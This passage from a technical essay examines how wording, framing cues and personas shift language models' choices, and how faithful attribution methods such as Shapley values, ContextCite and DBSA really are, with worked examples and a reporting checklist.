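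People's choices often depend on how the options are presented as well as on what they are. Psychologists call this framing. To test Muse Glimmer for it, Mohammadi inserted "only" before flight A's price of $200. With the rest of the prompt in its original wording, this raised the model's probability of choosing flight A from 0.438 to 0.531. Taken alone, this result suggests that the model is susceptible to framing.

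Mohammadi then added "only" to each of the 1,024 wordings from the edit game. It lowered the probability of flight A in 429 of them, left it unchanged in 248 and raised it in 347. The average effect was −0.01 log-odds. Adding "only" made no difference to the original prompt with "costs" replaced by "is priced at".

The counts show that the result at the original wording can't support a general claim about framing. The 42% reversal rate applies only to the 1,024 wordings, which are combinations of the same ten edits, and not to all possible phrasings. The edit game could detect the reversals because it runs complete prompts with and without the cue. In the word game for the prompt with "only", the cue got a credit of 0.07, and the credit of "$200" fell from 0.19 to 0.07. Those figures don't show that the cue's effect changes direction between wordings.

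Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that the effect of any targeted edit should be compared with that of harmless edits. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. They also reanalysed a study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests found an effect larger than that of paraphrases changing a similar share of the text. The method did detect a clear gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from short biographies.

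Muse Glimmer's framing effect fails this comparison. Starting from the original wording, the word "only" raised the log-odds by 0.38. Either joining the option lines or writing "is priced at" raised them by the same amount, and replacing "Flight" with "Option" raised them by 0.50. Four invisible characters produced a probability of 0.531, the same as "only" did.

But this is the least stable case in Mohammadi's data, and other cues had much steadier effects. On the same question, "only" lowered Gemma 4 31B's log-odds of choosing the cheaper flight in 1,021 of the 1,024 wordings, by an average of 3.0, which is far more than the effect of a typical harmless edit on this model. Muse Glimmer responded consistently when Mohammadi put "as much as" before flight B's price of $350. The phrase should make B look expensive, yet it made the model more likely to choose B in every wording. These models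 respond to such cues, sometimes strongly, but often in the opposite direction from what a marketer would expect.

### Personas

Researchers who simulate customers often begin with a persona, a description of the person the model should answer as. Without one, Gemma 4 12B chose flight A with a probability of 0.915. Adding "You are a consumer", which gives almost no information about the person, lowered the probability to 0.562, but the sentence got only 1% of the prompt's credit. Two descriptions of a budget-conscious consumer raised the probability to almost 1 and got 13% and 8% of the credit.

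The persona can have a large effect but receive little credit because it changes how the model uses the rest of the prompt. Across the sixteen flight questions, the budget-conscious descriptions raised Gemma 4 12B's median attribute share from 26% to 41%. Every model's median share was higher with a persona than without one, but Muse Glimmer's rose by at most 3.3 percentage points.

It isn't clear that the word "consumer" caused the drop to 0.562. The persona goes in a system message, a separate block of text before the question, and the original prompt had no such message, so part of the drop could come from adding any system message at all. Yang and colleagues include a control that would help test this, a fixed sentence unrelated to the topic.

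The budget-conscious description lowered willingness to pay, as one would hope. For Gemma 4 31B, the value of an hour fell from $51 to $25, far below the range of $44 to $57 that rewording alone produced. For Muse Glimmer, it fell from $61 to $46, just below the rewording range of $47 to $86. A researcher who tested only one wording could detect the persona's effect in the Gemma model but might mistake it for an effect of wording in Muse Glimmer.

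### Which edits are equivalent?

The edit game measures sensitivity to wording only if the edits keep the meaning. Mohammadi originally had twelve edits for the flight question and left out two because they arguably changed the meaning. One changed "do you prefer" to "would you choose", and a traveller on a budget may well prefer one flight and choose the other. The other changed "from Chicago to Atlanta" to "between Chicago and Atlanta", which loses the direction. Removing an edit requires recalculating the remaining credits, because they also depended on prompts that contained it.

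These exclusions are sensible, but they were made after the models had been run on all twelve edits. Mohammadi recommends that researchers list their edits, and say which ones only reword the question, before a model answers any prompt. Otherwise they could drop the edits that give inconvenient results. A check with edits written by another model adds little reassurance, because after the same exclusions the two lists differed in only one edit, which used "Respond with a single" instead of "Reply with one".

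An edit game also needs a rule for alternatives that can't occur together, such as replacing "Flight" with either "Option" or "Choice". Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, dealt with a similar problem for whole parts of a prompt. They gave two models the sum 3 + 2 after every combination of ten worked examples and at most one of seven instructions, 8,192 prompts in all. They adjusted the Shapley value to average only over combinations that can exist, and also fitted regressions to the scores. The sum of the separate effects explained 72% of the variation in scores for one model and 77% for the other. Each score came from a single reading without random sampling, so the rest must come from joint effects.

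### Answers of one letter

Mohammadi's scores depend on the model immediately answering "A" or "B". Like any log-odds between two answers, they can be misleading when neither answer is likely. On the original questions, the two letters usually had a combined probability above 90%, but for Gemma 4 12B it fell to 5% on one question. The risk is greater in the word game, where many prompts are mostly underscores.

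Mohammadi also switched off reasoning in Qwen and the Gemma models and used Muse Glimmer's lowest reasoning setting. With reasoning on, the probability of the first letter would no longer be the right score because, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out, it doesn't measure the probability of the answer a model gives after writing out its reasoning. Mohammadi suggests instead averaging the log-odds of the final answer over many sampled pieces of reasoning, which would take far more compute.

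Reasoning might also shrink the effects themselves. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on altered prompts and found that its accuracy fell slightly less when it reasoned step by step. The questions had correct answers, and reasoning can lead a model to the same answer from different wordings. A choice between a cheap flight and a fast one has no correct answer, so reasoning may do less to keep the choice the same when the wording changes.

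## Testing an attribution against the model

An analyst can turn any list of credits into a forecast and check it. To predict the score of a shortened prompt, start from the baseline's score and add the credits of the words that remain:

$$\hat v(S)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i.$$

In "not bad" the credits were +1 and 0, which gives:

| Words present | Forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
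| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | +1 | −1 |
| "bad" | 0 | −2 |
| "not" and "bad" | +1 | +1 |

According to the forecast, deleting "bad" leaves the score at 1, but the model gives −1. Completeness guarantees that the forecast is right for the empty and full prompts, so only the middle two rows test the credits.

An additive forecast has no term for the interaction of +4, so at least one of the four forecasts will be off by 1 or more, whatever starting value and credits one chooses.

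Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful to a model if it predicts the effects of a given family of changes to within a given tolerance. By this definition, the credits for "not bad" are faithful to word deletion with a tolerance of 2 but not with a tolerance of 1. A claim of faithfulness is therefore not very informative unless it names the changes and the tolerance. Madsen and colleagues also require validity, which they think methods that remove words lack, because the baseline is unlike the model's training data.

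### What the standard tests reward

Infidelity is the average squared error of the forecast. If $R$ is a randomly chosen set of words to remove, then

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in R}\phi_i-\bigl(v(N)-v(N\setminus R)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The result depends on which removals the tester includes. Here are three sets of credits for "not bad", where lower infidelity is better:

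| Credits for "not" and "bad" | Removing one word | Removing one word or both |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: 1 and 0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Leave-one-out effects: 3 and 2 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Best fit to the last column: 1.67 and 0.67 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Leave-one-out effects score best on the first test and worst on the second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that, for any fixed mix of changes, the credits with the lowest infidelity are a least-squares fit to that mix. The choice of removals therefore largely determines which method scores best.

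Two other common tests use only the ranking of the words. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ words with the most credit. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=v(N)-v(N\setminus T_k),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=v(N)-v(T_k).$$

High comprehensiveness means that the score falls a lot when the top words are removed. Low sufficiency, despite the name, is the good result, because it means that the top words alone nearly preserve the score. A deletion curve tracks the score as words are removed one by one in order of credit. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly. These tests don't check the sizes of the credits, so giving two words credits of 100 and 99 would produce the same results as giving them 1 and 0.

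Redundancy can make a good attribution look bad. If a prompt states a fact three times and the model needs only one copy, removing the highest-ranked copy changes nothing, so comprehensiveness at $k=1$ is zero. Sufficiency is also zero, which is a perfect score, because one copy is enough. Both scores are worth reporting, along with the results of removing the same number of random words.

Another problem is that when a test keeps each word with a probability based on its credit, a method that gives high credit to everything keeps more of the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same average amount of retained text. Even then, some tests favoured attributions concentrated on a few words that are enough for the answer, while others favoured attributions spread over broader evidence.

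### ContextCite and random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, built an attribution method directly around the additive forecast. It explains a statement in a model's answer by the sentences of the documents in its prompt:

1. Remove random sets of sentences, with each sentence equally likely to stay or go.
2. Measure the probability of the original statement each time, and convert it to log-odds.
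3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.
4. Use the weights as credits.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, because only two of the sentences mattered much and their effects were nearly additive.

To test the credits, the researchers used the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It draws new random sets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ and computes the rank correlation $\rho$ between the statement's probabilities $p(S_j)$ and the summed credits:

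$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Bigl(\bigl\{p(S_j)\bigr\},\ \Bigl\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\phi_i\Bigr\}\Bigr).$$

For the Shapley values of "not bad", the correlation over all four coalitions is 0.45. ContextCite does much better on documents. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, from July 2026, reports an LDS of 0.97 for Llama 3 8B on questions about Wikipedia articles and 0.87 on HotpotQA. So additive credits for whole sentences can rank the effects of removals well. But a rank correlation ignores the sizes of the effects, and as with SPEX, a good fit on random removals is weak evidence about the effects of small changes to the full prompt.

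ContextCite also has an advantage in this test, because it learns from the same kind of random removals that the LDS uses. Similarly, no ranking can beat leave-one-out effects when the test removes only the top sentence, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out. The July study's results for Qwen 3 8B on HotpotQA fit this pattern. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out effects, and removing its top sentence lowered the log-probability about twice as much as removing ContextCite's. ContextCite was slightly ahead on LDS, with 0.87 against 0.85.

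These tests are fair for learning what happens when sentences are missing. But they never include a reworded sentence, so a method can do well on them and still be wrong about the effect of rewording.

### Natural rewordings as a test

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replaced the removed words with fluent text. They took sentences that a small Gemma model had classified and masked the 10% of tokens to which the attribution gave the most credit. A second model, the editor, then filled the gaps with text meant to change the classification. If the classification stayed the same, they masked another 10%, up to half of the text. An attribution did well if the editor needed to change few tokens.

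They also measured how often each kind of alteration produced strange text, defined as text to which the classifier assigned a lower probability than to 99% of the original sentences. With a leave-one-out ranking and the instruction-tuned Gemma, the share of strange texts was 33% after deletion, 63% after attention masking and 97% after replacement with an unknown-word token. With three different editors, it was between 1% and 11%. The attribution methods also ranked similarly across the editors, but for this model their rankings varied a lot across the other replacements.

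Most methods did little better than a random ranking. On film-review sentences, the editor had to change an average of 44.8% of the tokens when the ranking was random, 44.7% with integrated gradients, 43.6% with KernelSHAP and 40.8% with the leave-one-out ranking. The cap of 50% compresses these differences, and integrated gradients used only five steps, far fewer than usual. Results were clearer on a version of Gemma fine-tuned for the task, where the editor had to change 33.5% of the tokens when they were ranked by the length of the gradient and 44.6% when the ranking was random, but integrated gradients and KernelSHAP were again close to random.

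Fluent replacements make this a stronger test than deletion, but the editor was trying to change the meaning, and testing claims about prompt sensitivity requires edits that preserve it. An analyst should write these edits before computing the credits, then check whether edits to high-credit words change the score most. Mohammadi came close to this by comparing the edit game with the word game, and found only weak correlations.

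An attribution can still suggest a useful edit. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, a small Llama model gave a garbled answer to a prompt that began with "Passage". The token "age" had negative credit, and the calculation showed that the model preferred "entence" in its place. The method could identify this alternative because it considers every possible replacement for a token, which replacing the token with a blank doesn't do. The evidence for the edit came from running the model again, which produced a more coherent answer when "Passage" was changed to "Sentence" or even to the nonsense word "Passentence".

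### Agreement between methods and known answers

Two attribution methods can agree and both be wrong about how a model will respond to an edit. For one of the invented models of "not bad", integrated gradients and the Shapley value gave identical credits, which lead to the same wrong prediction about deleting "bad". Agreement can also follow from the formulas. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a perfect rank correlation between SHAP and gradient methods on a linear classifier, and notes that this is a mathematical identity, not an empirical result.

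Disagreement between methods is also common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5. The survey recommends checking first that the methods use the same score and units, then that they use the same baseline and way of removing words, and then that sampling error is small. Only disagreement that remains after these checks is a real conflict, because otherwise the methods may be measuring different things.

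Another approach is to compare credits with sources that people have marked as correct. *TokenShapley* reports 92.5% accuracy with Llama 3 8B on QuoteSum, where each short answer comes from a labelled passage. A method that matches hidden states reached 83.9%. On Natural Questions, TokenShapley scored 0.417 and ContextCite 0.412 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But in the July study, TokenShapley had an LDS of only 0.12 on HotpotQA with a Llama model of the same size.

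TokenShapley's value function explains the gap. TokenShapley stores each document token together with the text before it. In the version tested, a coalition of these entries is worth 1 if the entry in it most similar to the current text continues with the answer's next token. The language model never has to answer with part of the documents removed, so the credits describe a search for matching text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to generate it. TokenShapley does well at corroborative attribution, which is mostly what human labels test.

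*MaxShapley* (2025) gives another reason not to treat such labels as the true Shapley values. On two of three datasets, its shortcut, which avoids judging a new answer for every subset of sources, matched the labels better than the full Shapley calculation did.

Planting a cause and checking whether the attribution finds it is a more informative test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted malicious instructions into documents, and ContextCite ranked the inserted text first more than 95% of the time. But these instructions were meant to override everything else, so they should be easier to find than wording with a subtle effect.

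Results also depend on how widely the evidence is spread. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), methods competing with the paper's own became much less faithful on film reviews, where many words carry the sentiment. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 real errors by language models and counted how many top-ranked tokens had to be masked before the wrong token stopped being the most likely. For one method, masking an average of 1.7 tokens was enough. This shows that those tokens were important for the error, but not that the model would have answered correctly without them.

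### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose a prompt includes the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and asks for the capital of France. Deleting the sentence will hardly change the answer, because the model learned the fact in training. That knowledge acts like another copy of the sentence, which the analyst can't delete by editing the prompt.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* studied this with three open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model further on a collection of cybersecurity documents, then tested the models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with six passages, three from that collection and three from documents outside it.

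They compared four methods' rankings of the passages before and after the extra training. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. They also adapted the methods to guess whether each passage came from the training collection. All the methods scored close to the 50% expected by chance, and the best reached 52%.

The researchers go too far in concluding that the methods are unfaithful when the prompt repeats what the model knows. Training produced a different model, which may use the passages differently, so a change in ranking can be correct. The labels also record only where a passage came from, not whether the model used it in a particular answer. But the study does support a narrower warning that a passage with low credit may still be relevant and support the answer.

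Testing an attribution only by removing passages can be misleading. In accuracy tests with Qwen 3 32B, giving the model only the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest produced the full gain in accuracy from having all six. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, because the other passages could partly replace them.

An analyst can test whether a model reads a passage by changing the facts in it. If the passage gives Lyon as the capital of France and the model answers "Lyon", it must have used the passage. If it still answers "Paris", it may have read the passage but answered from its training instead, so the test works best with invented facts that don't conflict with anything the model has learned.

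### Asking one question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved the impossibility theorems, note that once the user has defined a task, running the model repeatedly can work better than a complex attribution method. It also avoids dividing credit among the inputs. To learn whether rewording changes a judge model's verdict, one can write twenty acceptable paraphrases and run the model on each. If none changes the verdict, and the twenty are a random sample of the paraphrases that matter, then with 95% confidence fewer than 14% of such paraphrases would change it.

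If the model samples its answers randomly, each prompt needs repeated runs. With 400 answers to each of two prompts and a probability near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference is about seven percentage points either way. This sample size is enough to detect a large effect of wording but not one of two or three points.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, proposed Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA) for free-form answers from models whose internals are inaccessible. It works as follows:

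1. Sample several answers to the original prompt.
2. Replace one token with a near neighbour, a token with a similar embedding, and sample several answers to the new prompt.
3. Turn all the answers into embeddings and compare them in pairs.
4. Calculate how far apart the two groups of answers are, and a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the replacement had no effect.
5. Repeat this for other neighbours and other tokens, and average the results for each word.

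For step 4, Rauba and colleagues use the energy distance. If $d$ is the distance between two answers, $Y$ and $Y^*$ are answers to the original prompt, and $Z$ and $Z^*$ are answers to the changed one, it is

$$E=2\,\mathbb{E}[d(Y,Z)]-\mathbb{E}[d(Y,Y^*)]-\mathbb{E}[d(Z,Z^*)].$$

Suppose a model says "Yes" half the time and "No" the other half, and after the replacement it always says "Yes". If different answers have a distance of 1 and identical ones 0, then $E=2(0.5)-0.5-0=0.5$, so $E$ detects the change. The paper also states a simpler hypothesis test, which compares the average distance between the original and new answers with the average distance among the original answers. Both averages are 0.5 here, so that test would miss the change.

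For a fifty-word prompt, with three neighbours per word and twenty answers per prompt, DBSA needs 3,020 answers. Unlike an attribution, it doesn't need a baseline or prompts with many words missing. Its scores don't sum to a meaningful total, and because it changes one token at a time, it can't show interactions between tokens.

Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the embeddings and on finding good neighbours. This matters for prompt sensitivity because "increase" and "decrease" may be close neighbours, so a large score may show that the model responds correctly to a change in meaning. Embeddings of the answers can also miss a negation.

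Averaging p-values across neighbours can hide a clear effect. For example, 0.001 for one neighbour and 0.6 for another average to about 0.3. The average of two p-values is also not a valid p-value. Testing fifty words at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on average if none of the words mattered. In a clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the model is stable, but there may also have been too few samples to detect an effect.

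The researchers ran DBSA with seven older models on the clinical prompt. The rank correlations between models' word scores ranged from only −0.07 to 0.44, and the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14. The researchers attribute these low correlations to differences between the models. Sampling noise would also lower the correlations, so testing this explanation requires knowing how well two runs of the same model agree.

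### Inputs and internal computation

The tests so far examine how the output depends on the input. Two programs could answer sums differently, one by adding the numbers and the other by looking up the result in a table. If they give the same answers to every possible prompt, no deletion or rewording can distinguish them. Likewise, even a perfect forecast of a language model's scores would not show how the model computes them.

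To get evidence about a model's computation, researchers have to change something inside the model, as Ok and Lee did when they blocked attention from the answer options to the passage. Credits calculated for internal features also need this kind of test. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested SHAP credits for GPT-2 features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate features. The researchers changed 116 features and compared the effects with the credits from a linear classifier. The correlation was 0.24 for the importance of the features and only 0.03 for the direction of their effects. A simple probe without SHAP reached 0.36 for direction.

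Part of this gap may come from the test. The credits were for features at the last token, while the intervention changed those features at every token, and the researchers used different scores for the two. A fairer test would change the features only at the last token.

### What to publish with the credits

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It was written for machine learning in general. For a prompt, the items would look like this:

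| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model and score | Exact model version, full prompt, sampling and reasoning settings, and the answer and scale used for the score |
| Units | Which pieces are players, which text stays fixed, and any rescaling or removal of signs |
| Baseline | Its exact wording and score, or the source of random replacements |
| Value function | What happens to absent words |
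| Path or coalitions | The path and number of steps, or the way of sampling coalitions |
| Axioms | Which ones hold for this method and this score |
| Approximation | Number of runs, random seeds and standard errors |
| Sanity checks | Whether the credits change when the model's weights or training labels are randomized |
| Faithfulness and stability | Forecast errors for stated changes, and how much the credits vary under small ones |
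| Known failures | Problems likely in this case, such as repeated facts or facts the model already knows |

The survey presents the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Its sanity checks are hard to apply to a commercial language model, since users can't randomize the weights. They are also of little use for testing credits computed only from the model's outputs, because randomizing the weights would change the outputs and almost certainly the credits.

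The faithfulness item needs a point of comparison. One of the survey's examples reports an infidelity of 0.012, which could be small or large depending on the scale of the score. Including the error of a simple alternative, such as always predicting the average change, would help. If the report draws conclusions about prompt wording, the tested changes should include rewordings chosen in advance.

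The most useful addition would be a file listing every prompt the analyst ran and its score. For Mohammadi's game with eleven edits, the file would need only 2,048 rows. Others could use it to recompute the credits, look up the effect of an edit in a particular wording, and find prompts on which the additive forecast fails.
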